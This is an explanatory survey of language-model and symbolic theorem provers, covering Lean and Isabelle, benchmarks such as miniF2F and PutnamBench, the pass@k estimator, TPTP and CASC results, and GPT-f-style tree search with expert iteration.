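# Language-model provers on Lean and Isabelle benchmarks, and whether theorem proving changed course

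## Proof assistants, benchmarks and how provers are scored

Automated theorem proving is the search for mathematical proofs by computer. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1950s, for most of that time by building symbolic provers, which derive consequences from axioms using hand-designed inference rules and heuristics for choosing which derivations to try first. In the past few years, researchers have also built provers in which a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) writes all or part of a proof and a proof assistant checks it.

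A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks each step. Mathematicians use them to verify long and complicated arguments, and engineers use them to verify software such as the core of an operating system. Most language-model provers work in Lean or Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013. Its current version, Lean 4, cannot run files written for Lean 3, so some older benchmarks exist in two versions. Almost every Lean proof uses mathlib, a large shared library of formalised mathematics.

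### A short proof in Lean

The textbook published by Lean has an example small enough to show whole, here with its assumptions renamed:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h1
  apply And.intro
  exact h2
  exact h1
```

The first line is the statement. Let p and q be any two propositions, and assume both: h1 is the name of the assumption that p holds, h2 of the assumption that q holds. The claim after the last colon is "p and q and p", which Lean reads as "p, and also (q and p)". The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. At every point Lean displays the proof state, meaning the goals still to be proved with the facts available for each. The facts stay the same throughout this proof, and the goals change as follows:

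| After the tactic | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| (start) | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | p; q ∧ p |
| `exact h1` | q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | q; p |
| `exact h2` | p |
| `exact h1` | none |

`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B make a proof of "A and B". Applying it backwards splits one goal into two. `exact h1` closes a goal by naming the assumption that matches it. If the fourth tactic had been `exact h1`, Lean would have stopped there with an error, because h1 proves p and the goal was q.

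As the tactics run, they build a proof term, here `fun p q h1 h2 => ⟨h1, h2, h1⟩`, which means roughly "given the two assumptions, return the first, the second and the first again". When no goals remain, the kernel, the small trusted core that accepts or rejects a finished proof, checks this term and not the tactics. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel only has to work out the term's type and compare it with the statement. Here the two match, so the kernel accepts the proof. A two-line script for the same theorem produces exactly the same term.

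Real proofs use much stronger tactics. Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition asks for a proof that, for all integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) prints a Lean proof found by OpenAI's model GPT-4. The only inventive step is a single line that supplies the values a − 1, b − 1 and 1. Symbolic automation handles the rest, with the tactic `linarith` proving that the three numbers are positive and `ring` multiplying out the equation.

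Isabelle is built on higher-order logic, whereas Lean is built on a type theory, and Isabelle's kernel relies on only a handful of axioms and inference rules. Isabelle users tend to write a proof as a chain of intermediate claims, much as a textbook would, and to prove the steps between them with Sledgehammer, a tool that calls symbolic provers. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a proof in this style that the square root of 2 is irrational.

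### What the kernel guarantees

The kernel checks the finished proof term whatever its origin, so it matters little to the result that tactics can be large programs with bugs or that language models make things up. According to the Lean reference manual, the worst a faulty tactic can cause is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof". A language model can therefore guess thousands of times without a human checking each attempt.

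Lean has a few known loopholes. The keyword `sorry` closes any goal with only a warning, and a file can declare its own axioms. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes both, because a clean proof depends on at most Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious code and recommends a tool called comparator for high-stakes cases. Comparator builds the suspect file in a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one that was set.

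The kernel itself can also have bugs, as two in Lean's showed in July 2026. On 22 July, a release by Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because the proof exploited a different bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reposted on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of a false statement on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, an independent checker called Nanoda had also missed the error, and Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

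If the kernel is sound, a checked proof must be a correct proof of the formal statement. Kernel bugs are probably a minor concern for benchmark scores, because a prover would have to trigger one by chance while working on an ordinary contest problem, and anyone who keeps the proofs can recheck them with the repaired kernel.

The statement is a weaker point, because the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, not the original English problem. If someone formalising a contest question types "n > 0" where the contest had "n > 1", or leaves out a condition, the kernel still checks proofs against what was typed, which may be easier than the intended problem, harder, or false. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and English statements for more than half the problems in the field's most used benchmark.

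### miniF2F

Before 2021, researchers mostly tested a prover on theorems held out from the library of its own proof assistant. Scores in Lean and Isabelle therefore could not be compared, and many of the theorems were technical lemmas that mathematicians would not recognise as problems. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) introduced a common test. The name stands for "formal to formal", the format of a proposed challenge to build a system that receives formal statements of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, returns formal proofs and wins a gold medal.

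miniF2F has 488 problems. Zheng and colleagues divided them at random into 244 for validation, on which developers may tune their systems, and 244 for the test, with the same mixture in each half:

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 20 |
| AIME (invitational US high-school contest) | 15 |
| AMC (US multiple-choice contests) | 45 |
| MATH dataset, algebra | 70 |
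| MATH dataset, number theory | 60 |
| Written for the benchmark: algebra | 18 |
| Written for the benchmark: number theory | 8 |
| Written for the benchmark: induction | 8 |

miniF2F is often called an olympiad benchmark, but most of it is easier than that suggests. Fewer than one problem in ten comes from the IMO. More than half come from MATH, a collection of school-level competition problems graded from 1 (easiest) to 5, with all five grades about equally represented. A good high-school student could do many of them. Zheng and colleagues proved 44 of the 244 test problems with a simple search that used no learning and tried a fixed list of Lean tactics in order.

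A typical easy problem is to prove that if a² + b² = 2 for real numbers a and b, then ab ≤ 1. A student would note that (a − b)² cannot be negative, so 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. In Lean, the whole proof is one call to the tactic `nlinarith`, but the tactic fails unless the prover supplies a few useful facts, including that (a − b)² is at least zero. The prover has to generate these facts itself because they are not in the problem statement.

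The problems are mostly algebra, number theory and inequalities, which were practical to formalise. There is little geometry or combinatorics because the libraries of most proof assistants covered little of either in 2021. Questions of the form "find all n such that..." are not theorems until someone supplies the answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote the answer into the statement and asked only for a proof that it is right, which they admit is sometimes much easier than the original problem. This affects many of the IMO problems.

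At its release, the benchmark covered Lean and Metamath, and parts of it were available in Isabelle and HOL Light. Metamath is a proof assistant with a single substitution rule and no tactics. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the Isabelle versions were added to the benchmark's repository in March 2022. Volunteers later moved the Lean statements from Lean 3 to Lean 4.

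### PutnamBench, ProofNet and PISA

The Putnam competition is the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Thousands take it each year, in two three-hour sessions of six problems each, and every answer needs a written proof. The best performers are often former IMO medallists. The problems require university subjects that the IMO leaves out, such as analysis and abstract algebra, and one problem often combines several of them.

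Tsoukalas and colleagues formalised 640 of these problems by hand in both Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Coq, a third proof assistant. Writing a problem in one language took about 25 minutes, and a second person spent about 10 minutes checking it. The Lean set has since grown to 672 problems in its 2026 version, so early and late scores are out of different totals. PutnamBench is much harder than miniF2F. In the first PutnamBench trials, GPT-4 had ten attempts at each of the 640 Lean problems and proved one, the 1988 problem with the three values.

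PutnamBench also differs in keeping answers outside the theorem statements. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask the contestant to find an answer before proving it correct. One from 2008 asks for all continuously differentiable functions that send every rational number to a rational number with the same denominator, and the answer is x + n and −x + n for any integer n. A tester can either give the prover the answer or make the prover find it. Having the prover find it is closer to what the students faced, and two PutnamBench scores are comparable only if both testers made the same choice.

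*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tests textbook knowledge with 371 exercises stated in Lean 3, drawn mainly from popular undergraduate textbooks on analysis, linear and abstract algebra, and topology. They range from direct applications of a definition to problems that need ingenuity. One asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow subgroup, a standard exercise for a second course in algebra. The English proof printed beside it starts with a group of 351 elements instead and then factorises 351 wrongly, mistakes that a proof assistant would catch.

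The PISA benchmark takes its theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection of Isabelle work, mostly on mathematics and on the verification of software and hardware. None were written as test problems. The benchmark is named after Portal to ISAbelle, a tool for extracting proofs from Isabelle's libraries that Jiang, Li and colleagues presented in *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)*. Jiang and colleagues put 95% of the archive's theorems into training, 1% into validation and 4% into the test portion, then drew 3,000 test theorems at random. Such a set has no human pass mark. Some of its theorems are routine lemmas that an Isabelle user can prove in one line, and others rest on a long development that a newcomer would need days to learn. Unlike contest problems, PISA measures how useful a prover would be to someone already working in Isabelle.

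### Counting attempts: pass@k

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may fail to solve a problem on one attempt and succeed on the next. A score therefore means little without the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts produces a proof that the proof assistant accepts.

The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts at every problem and count the successes, but luck makes that figure jump about from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the method that became standard. Make n attempts at a problem, with n at least k, and let c be the number that check. Now imagine picking k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do so, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of those ways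 pick nothing but failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. The estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions it averages out at the true value.

If a prover makes 64 attempts at a problem and 2 pass the proof checker, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 62/64, or 3.1%. For k = 32, a random sample of 32 attempts contains no success only if both successes are among the other 32. The probability of that is (32/64) × (31/63), or 24.6%, so pass@32 is 75.4%. Estimating pass@32 directly from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 2/64)^32, gives 63.8%, nearly twelve points lower. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

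The same 64 proofs thus give the model a score of 3.1% at pass@1 or 75.4% at pass@32 on this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the higher score is partly misleading for programming problems, because pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct sample, and a programmer who wants one suggestion has no oracle. In Lean, the kernel is that oracle. It immediately picks out a correct proof among the 32, so a high pass@32 describes a result the user can get by generating 32 attempts.

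An attempt is one generated text for a model that writes a complete proof in one pass, but a whole search for a prover that works step by step. In the first miniF2F experiments, a single attempt could expand 128 proof states and try 16 tactics at each, about 2,000 tactics in all. Two provers with the same pass@1 may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

### Whether the results mark a break

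Symbolic provers improved slowly for decades, and since 1993 their developers have measured them on a problem library called TPTP. Language models have been tested on a different benchmark, miniF2F, where the first result, in 2021, was a pass@8 of 29.2% in Lean. The best systems now prove nearly all of it. The two records cover different problems, and the number of attempts varies enormously among the language-model results. It is therefore unclear whether the results since 2021 mark a break in the progress of theorem proving or whether much of the apparent break comes from the change of test.

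## How symbolic provers improved before and alongside language models

Symbolic provers have been tested for much longer than language models, mostly on TPTP. Many of the strongest, including Vampire and E, are saturation provers, which derive consequences from a set of formulas until they reach a contradiction or run out of time.

### How a saturation prover works

To show that a conclusion follows from some axioms, the prover assumes that the axioms are true and the conclusion is false, then looks for a contradiction. Suppose the goal is to prove that 7 is odd from the axioms that every prime greater than 2 is odd, 7 is prime, and 7 is greater than 2. The prover adds the negated goal, "7 is not odd", and rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of simple claims or denials joined by "or", so "if x is prime and greater than 2, then x is odd" becomes the first line below.

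| Clause | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. x is not prime, or x is not greater than 2, or x is odd | axiom |
| 2. 7 is prime | axiom |
| 3. 7 is greater than 2 | axiom |
| 4. 7 is not odd | negated goal |
| 5. 7 is not prime, or 7 is not greater than 2 | 1 and 4, with x = 7 |
| 6. 7 is not greater than 2 | 5 and 2 |
| 7. (empty clause) | 6 and 3 |

Lines 5 to 7 come from one rule, called resolution. If one clause contains a claim and another contains its denial, the prover cancels the pair and joins what is left. An empty clause has no part that could be true, so reaching it means the assumptions contradict each other. The axioms are assumed to hold, so the negated goal must be false.

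Provers handle equations with a further rule, superposition, which uses an equation to replace a term inside another clause. Given f(a) = b and a clause that contains f(a), the prover can derive the same clause with b in place of f(a). It replaces larger terms with smaller ones, according to a fixed ordering, because rewriting in both directions would produce far more clauses.

A real problem may have thousands of axioms, with no indication of which few the proof needs, so the prover has to search. It keeps one set of clauses it has processed and another of clauses still waiting. It repeatedly picks a waiting clause, simplifies it, combines it with every processed clause that fits, and adds the results to the waiting set. Simplification includes rewriting x + 0 to x and deleting any clause that is a special case of another. This pruning is important because each new clause can combine with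 all the earlier ones, and the waiting set can easily reach millions of clauses.

The choice of the next clause largely decides whether the prover finds a proof in time. The usual heuristic prefers short clauses, because the prover is trying to derive the empty clause, but occasionally takes the oldest one so that none is ignored indefinitely. No single strategy works for every problem, so modern provers run many, one after another or in parallel. The prover E has 420 built-in strategies, chosen from about 1,615 that its developer has evaluated, according to the developer's description in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026). For each class of problem, E starts with the strategy that solved the most problems of that class in past tests, then repeatedly adds the one that solved the most of those remaining.

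### How a hammer uses these provers

Saturation provers accept a few hundred or a few thousand axioms in a fairly simple logic, while an Isabelle user has a goal in a richer logic and a library with many thousands of facts. Sledgehammer applies these provers to Isabelle goals in four steps.

Sledgehammer first ranks the library's facts by their likely relevance to the goal and keeps perhaps a few hundred. The ranking uses the symbols each fact shares with the goal and a model trained on which facts earlier proofs used. Sledgehammer then translates the goal and the selected facts into the input languages of several external provers and runs them at once for some seconds. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer identifies the facts it used, often only a handful, and passes them to a small prover inside Isabelle. That prover searches again using only those facts, and Isabelle's kernel checks every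 step. The user gets a short command to paste into the proof.

A bug in Vampire or E therefore cannot make Isabelle accept an invalid proof, and neither can a faulty tactic. The drawback is that a goal may stay open even after an external prover has proved it, if the prover inside Isabelle cannot reproduce the argument.

CASC, the yearly competition of symbolic provers, has included a division of problems generated by Sledgehammer, with a much shorter time limit than the other divisions, according to Vampire's developers. In 2025 the division had 1,000 problems, of which Vampire 5.0 proved 434 and E proved 429. E proved 36 that no other entrant did, so a tool like Sledgehammer can prove more by running several provers side by side.

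### TPTP ratings from 2011 to 2023

TPTP's maintainers run the available provers on all the problems each can attempt and give every problem a difficulty rating. They do this separately for each of 223 classes of similar problems, such as first-order theorems with equality. Within each class, they first exclude any prover if another solves all the same problems and more. A problem's rating is the share of the remaining provers that fail to solve it, from 0.00 if they all solve it to 1.00 if none does.

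If four provers remain and three fail on a problem, its rating is 0.75. If a new prover also fails on it but solves other problems that no prover had solved, the rating rises to 0.80, even though no existing prover has become worse at solving the problem. The maintainers therefore also track a "monotonised" rating, which can fall but never rise.

TPTP's *Overview of the Empirical Assessment*, which covers November 2015 to June 2023, reports stronger progress up to 2018, less from 2019 to 2022, and some more in 2023. Provers solved 19,762 of the 25,325 problems assessed (78%) in 2015 and 20,227 (80%) in 2023.

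The gain of two percentage points in almost eight years somewhat understates the provers' progress. Of the 5,563 problems that no prover could solve when they entered the library, 1,009, or nearly one in five, had been solved in at least one release by 2023. The net gain is only 465 because provers also stop solving some problems they used to solve. A change that helps with one kind of problem can make a prover fail on another, and in one class of equational problems, 23 fewer were solved in one release than in the one before.

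The 2015 figure also involves some guesswork. The maintainers could not run old provers on problems added later, so they applied each such problem's first rating to all earlier years. A problem that was added in 2021 and solved at once therefore counts as solved in 2015 too. About 2,600 problems were counted this way, which may hide some progress. Another 1,854 were unsolved when added, and the maintainers assumed that earlier provers would also have failed on them. They judge that the adjustments together slightly overstate progress.

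The ratings show a similar pattern. An earlier analysis of 14,527 unchanged problems from 2011 to 2016 found a clear decline in average difficulty. The same analysis of 16,236 problems from 2015 to 2023 found no clear decline. According to TPTP, the raw ratings were generally stable and the monotonised ones fell, "but not dramatically". Both analyses excluded problems whose rating stayed at 0.00 or 1.00 throughout, so they describe the middle of the range.

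Progress was limited and came in bursts, often from a single new version of one prover. Vampire 4.2, released in 2017, proved 72 first-order theorems that no prover had proved before. Among problems involving arithmetic, the number solved rose from 915 to 1,009 in one release, after Vampire's developers integrated Z3, a solver with built-in procedures for arithmetic. In 2019, the prover E found the first automatic proof of a theorem in Tarski's geometry that Art Quaife had posed as a challenge in 1989.

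The maintainers do not know why progress slowed, but they offer several possible reasons:

- Developers spent their effort on breadth. E handled only untyped first-order problems in 2015 and had added typed and higher-order logic by 2019, which does nothing for its score on the old problems.
- Building a competitive new prover is hard, and the leading groups attract the best people.
- New provers with unusual methods push up the ratings of the problems they fail on.
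- Research on machine learning for provers concentrated on large sets of similar problems with a shared vocabulary, so its gains did not carry over to a mixed library.
- SMT solvers, which decide formulas about arithmetic, arrays and similar structures, drew effort away.
- CASC's choice of divisions directs developers' effort, and the competition may reward small improvements over new ideas.

The effect of new provers on ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because the monotonised ratings, which it does not affect, also barely moved. A shift to breadth seems more plausible than a lack of ideas, since developers extended the same few provers to many new logics in those years.

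More computing time would not have helped the provers much. The maintainers plotted how long each prover took on the problems it solved, from fastest to slowest. Every prover solved most of these problems quickly, then its times rose sharply. The maintainers call the point where this rise begins the "Peter Principle Point". Beyond it, a linear increase in time yields few further solutions. They allow 300 seconds of processor time per problem and consider that enough to pass this point, so their analysis does not adjust for hardware.

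### CASC in 2025 and 2026

CASC draws fresh problems from TPTP every year, mostly ones with difficulty ratings between 0.21 and 0.99, so it largely leaves out problems that nearly every prover solves or that none solves. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, but the organisers re-enter earlier winners, so old and new provers can be compared on the same problems.

Vampire 5.0 won all eight divisions of CASC-30 in 2025. According to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025), no prover had done that before. TPTP's results show how it did against Vampire 4.9, the version from the year before, in the six divisions where both ran:

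| Division | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Vampire 4.9 | Best other prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | 466 | 402 |
| Higher-order theorems | 500 | 449 | 455 | 415 |
| Typed theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | 123 | 108 |
| Single equations | 300 | 263 | 258 | 258 |
| Sledgehammer problems | 1,000 | 434 | 441 | 429 |
| Hard challenge problems | 101 | 69 | 70 | 46 |

In 2025, the new champion solved 1,801 problems against its predecessor's 1,813, and fewer in four of the six divisions. It did slightly better on the 43 first-order problems that were new to the library, solving 33 against 30. In TPTP's 2024 results, by contrast, Vampire 4.9 led Vampire 4.8 by 463 to 447 on higher-order theorems and by 164 to 136 on arithmetic.

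Symbolic provers have clearly improved over a longer period. CASC enters a 2009 version of Prover9 every year as a fixed point of comparison. In 2025 it proved 119 of the 500 first-order theorems, about a quarter of Vampire's total. Prover9 uses only one of the eight processor cores, but that probably explains little of the gap. Jeff Machado expects his 2026 version to solve only about a third more problems than the original, even though it adds parallel search, 96 strategies and automatic axiom selection to the old inference algorithms.

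CASC-J13 took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026, with 23 provers and four divisions. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire, now at version 5.0.1, won all four divisions.

Each prover in CASC runs on one eight-core Intel processor with at most 128 GiB of memory. The rules set a limit of at least 120 seconds per problem, and the limit in a run log published by TPTP (2026) is 180 seconds. No rule bans language models, but these conditions practically exclude large ones, which normally run on graphics processors. On eight cores, a model with billions of parameters might write a page or two in three minutes. The rules also forbid storing solutions to individual problems, and the developer of a model trained on much of the web would struggle to show that its training data contained none. CASC therefore measures what a prover can do with little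 time and computing power, and its results cannot be used to judge how a language model would perform on the same problems.

### Learned guidance

Machine learning has nevertheless entered the competition in smaller forms. The most ambitious is in Vampire 5.0.1, where a neural network can entirely replace the ordinary heuristic for choosing the next clause. Vampire's developers trained several networks on TPTP problems. According to the system description in Sutcliffe's proceedings, the networks did worse on held-out problems than on the training problems, but still better than the ordinary heuristic. In an earlier experiment with a short computing limit, a neural clause selector in Vampire solved 20% more unseen TPTP problems than the strategy it had initially learned from.

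Other entrants use simpler methods. Drodi scores clauses with a support vector machine, a classifier much older than today's neural networks. IProver learns which combinations of settings to schedule, and the 2026 Prover9 selects its strategies with a decision tree of 147 nodes. Twee, which specialises in equations, does not tune its strategy to the problem. Learning can hardly explain Vampire's dominance, since it had already won every division in 2025, before its developers introduced the networks.

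Learned guidance has achieved more on the library of Mizar, one of the oldest proof assistants. In 2013 Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban automatically proved 40.6% of the library's theorems with symbolic provers, using machine learning to select facts. By 2023 Urban and other colleagues had reached about 60%. The share rose to 75% when they gave the provers exactly the facts used in the human-written proofs, so finding the right facts in the library was still much of the difficulty.

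Much of the work in between was on how provers choose clauses. In 2019 Jan Jakubův and Urban trained a model to distinguish clauses that had contributed to earlier proofs from clauses that had not, and used it to guide E. Running a single strategy, E proved 70% more Mizar theorems with the model than without it. The gain would probably be smaller with a full schedule of strategies, since some strategies already prove theorems that others miss.

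Symbolic provers improved by half on Mizar over a decade in which their TPTP ratings were mostly flat. This fits well with the maintainers' point about similar problems. Mizar's theorems share one vocabulary, so a model can learn that a certain lemma about finite sets, for example, tends to be useful. TPTP mixes problems from algebra, geometry, software verification and many other sources, and the same symbol may mean different things in each.

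### Symbolic scores on miniF2F

A few researchers have also run symbolic tools on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, without any language model. Xu (2026), in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*, collects the results and adds a new one:

| Tool | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 10.4% | Isabelle, with external symbolic provers |
| Lean `tidy` | 18.0% | Lean 3, fixed list of tactics, 2021 |
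| Lean `grind` | 32.4% (79) | Lean 4, built-in automation |
| Dafny | 38.9% (95) | problems translated into another language, no proof supplied |
| ViaLean | 50.0% (122) | Lean 4, search combined with mathlib's tactics |

The five scores come from different kinds of tools, with different libraries and differently worded problem statements, so a gap of a few points between neighbouring rows means little. The `tidy` score comes from the simple search by Zheng and colleagues. `Grind` is a more recent Lean tactic that combines reasoning about equalities, case splits and arithmetic. Dafny is a language for verified programming that passes proof obligations to an SMT solver. Mantas Baksys and colleagues, who also measured `grind`, first had to translate the problems into Dafny.

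Sledgehammer's low score is a poor measure of its value to Isabelle users, because contest problems often involve calculation with particular numbers. Sledgehammer is better at finding the few library lemmas that together prove a goal, which users need more often in everyday formalisation than in contests.

ViaLean, which Xu presented in a 2026 preprint, searches over proof states. From each state it tries several families of moves, such as rewriting, splitting a goal or arguing by contradiction, and takes candidates from each family in turn so that a family with many options doesn't crowd out the rest. When two sequences of tactics lead to the same state, it merges them and keeps what it has already proved there. It looks a few steps ahead before committing to a move, and hands small remaining goals to mathlib's automation. Its score of 50.0% equals the one Xu lists for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5,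 a 2024 language model that was given 32 attempts per problem.

That is a striking result for a program without a model, but it rests on a single-author preprint. Xu excluded the answer declarations and disabled retrieval of the target theorem, which removes the most obvious way to cheat. However, Xu gives a score only for the complete system. The preprint describes an equal-compute comparison that would separate the effects of the components but reports no results from it, so it is unclear whether the score comes mostly from merging states, from the lookahead or simply from mathlib's tactics.

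Between 2021 and 2026 the best symbolic score in Lean rose by 32 percentage points, from 18.0% to 50.0%, and the tactics could account for much of that rise. `Grind` alone scores 14.4 points above `tidy`, so built-in automation without ViaLean's search covers nearly half of the increase. Part of that gap, however, may come from the move to Lean 4 and from corrections to the problem statements. Mathlib also grew in those years, and a lemma that a prover once had to derive may now be a single library call. Running the old `tidy` search with today's library and tactics would show how much of the rise is due to Lean itself, and running ViaLean with the tactics of 2021 would show how much is due to better search.

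Tuning to a fixed set of problems may also have helped. TPTP's maintainers keep adding problems because developers can otherwise tune their provers until the provers solve almost all of the set. MiniF2F has had largely the same problems since 2021, and its test half is public.

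## Predicting one proof step at a time: GPT-f, expert iteration and tree search

The first language-model provers searched through many small steps, as symbolic provers do, but used a neural network to propose the steps. Polu and Sutskever (2020) introduced this design in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* with GPT-f, OpenAI's prover for Metamath. They thought automated provers were especially weak at inventing new mathematical terms and hoped that a language model could do it.

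Their example is the theorem 3 + 2 = 5. Metamath's library proves it with the rule that if two things equal the same middle term, they equal each other. The goal fixes the two ends, 3 + 2 and 5, but doesn't indicate what the middle term should be. The library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two easier goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5. A language model trained on many such proofs can guess "4 + 1".

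### Best-first search

The model trains on human proofs cut into pairs, each consisting of a goal and the step a person applied to it. To prove a new theorem, the prover then works as follows:

1. It passes a proof state to the model, which proposes several tactics and assigns each a probability.
2. The proof assistant runs each tactic. The prover discards those that fail and keeps the new proof states that the others produce.
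3. It scores each new state and adds it to a queue.
4. It takes the state with the highest score from the queue and returns to step 1. It stops when no goals remain or the budget runs out.

The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that led to the state:

score(s_L) = log p(a_0 | s_0) + log p(a_1 | s_1) + … + log p(a_{L−1} | s_{L−1}).

Here s_0 is the theorem, s_t is the state after t tactics, and a_t is the tactic applied to s_t. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the prover always expands the state whose path from the theorem has the highest probability under the model. Scores are never above zero, and the best score is the one closest to zero.

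*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a four-tactic Lean proof that, for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. To illustrate how the search proceeds, suppose a model proposes the tactics below for this theorem, with invented probabilities. `cases k` splits the theorem into the case k = 0 and the case where k is the successor of another number. `induction k` makes the same split but also supplies the induction hypothesis for the second case.

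| State expanded | Tactic and probability | New state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | `cases k`, 0.5 | A | −0.69 |
| Theorem | `induction k`, 0.3 | B | −1.20 |
| A | `exact h₀`, 0.4 | C | −1.61 |
| B | `exact h₀`, 0.8 | D | −1.43 |
| D | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff`, 0.9 | E | −1.53 |
| E | `exact k_ih`, 0.95 | no goals left | proof found |

The prover expands A first because `cases k` scored higher. That produces only C, which scores worse than B, so the prover goes back to B. It then stays on B's branch because D and E both score better than C. If the model had given the `rw` tactic a probability of 0.8, E would have scored −1.65 and the prover would have tried C before E.

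Every extra tactic lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so this rule puts long proofs at a disadvantage. The prover tends to try many short paths before following any of them far. Most search-based provers nevertheless adopted GPT-f's approach, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024).

### GPT-f in Metamath and Lean

Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f on Metamath's main library, which has about 38,000 theorems and 3 million proof steps, and held out about 1,000 theorems for testing. Their best model, which had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system.

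Repeated attempts account for part of that lead. The same model proved 42.9% of the validation theorems with two attempts per theorem and 56.5% with 32. Each attempt could expand 256 goals and try 32 proof steps on each.

Pretraining on general and mathematical text helped more than enlarging the network. With four attempts per theorem, the 774-million-parameter model proved 31.6% when trained on Metamath alone, and a model about a fifth of the size proved 29.0%. The larger model proved 39.6% after first training on general web text, and 42.6% after further training on mathematical papers, code and questions from a mathematics forum. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the 774-million-parameter one, perhaps because the Metamath library was too small for the extra parameters to help.

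Polu and Sutskever also trained the model on the outcomes of its own searches to predict whether a goal would eventually be proved, and used this prediction to choose the next goal. Two rounds of training raised the score from 42.6% to 47.2%. Retraining on the newly found proofs without the prediction gave only 43.2%.

Tactics make Lean proofs much shorter than Metamath proofs, but Lean's library offered less training data. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) extracted more data from the same library. They turned its proof terms, which hold far more detail than the tactics people write, into nine extra training tasks. These included naming the next lemma a proof uses, filling in a missing part of a proof term, and guessing a theorem's name from its statement.

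Training on these exercises alongside ordinary tactic prediction raised the share of held-out mathlib theorems proved by an 837-million-parameter model from 32.2% to 48.4%. Smaller models with the same training reached 39.8% (163 million parameters) and 35.1% (121 million). To test whether the extra data helped only by stopping the model from memorising its small set of tactics, Han and colleagues applied dropout, a standard remedy for memorisation, without the extra exercises. The score rose only to 33.6%.

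They also tested the model on 2,807 theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks after they collected their data, and it proved 37.1%, down from 48.4% on the original test set. Many of the new theorems were trivial. The tactic `refl`, which only checks whether a statement holds by definition, proved 11.6% of the new theorems but only 1.1% of the original test set. The fall in the model's success rate therefore understates the difficulty of new material.

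This Lean version of GPT-f is the model that scored 29.2% at pass@8 in the first miniF2F experiments.

### Expert iteration

A fixed library has only so many human proofs for a model to learn from. A prover can make new training data by finding proofs itself, but it finds none if its practice problems are all too hard. In games such as Go, a program can play against itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. A prover has no such opponent, so in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) gave the model statements of graded difficulty without their proofs. As the model improves, it should be able to prove harder statements, and those proofs become training data.

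Their algorithm starts with a base model trained on human proofs. The same network learns to propose tactics and to predict how long a proof of a given goal will be. Each round has four steps:

1. Search for proofs of the practice statements, expanding up to 512 states per attempt and trying 8 tactics at each.
2. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts and add their steps to the tactic data, without duplicates.
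3. Label each goal visited in the successful searches with the length of its shortest known proof, or as unproved, and add it to the data for the length predictor.
4. Retrain the base model on the human proofs and everything collected so far, then start the next round with the new model.

The length predictor sorts goals into 11 bins. Bin 0 is for goals the prover has not proved, bin 1 for proofs longer than 20 tactics, and bin 10 for the shortest proofs. A goal's value is the average bin number, weighted by the model's probabilities and scaled so that a probability of 1 on bin 10 gives a value of 1. The search expands the state with the highest value, instead of ranking states by their sum of log-probabilities.

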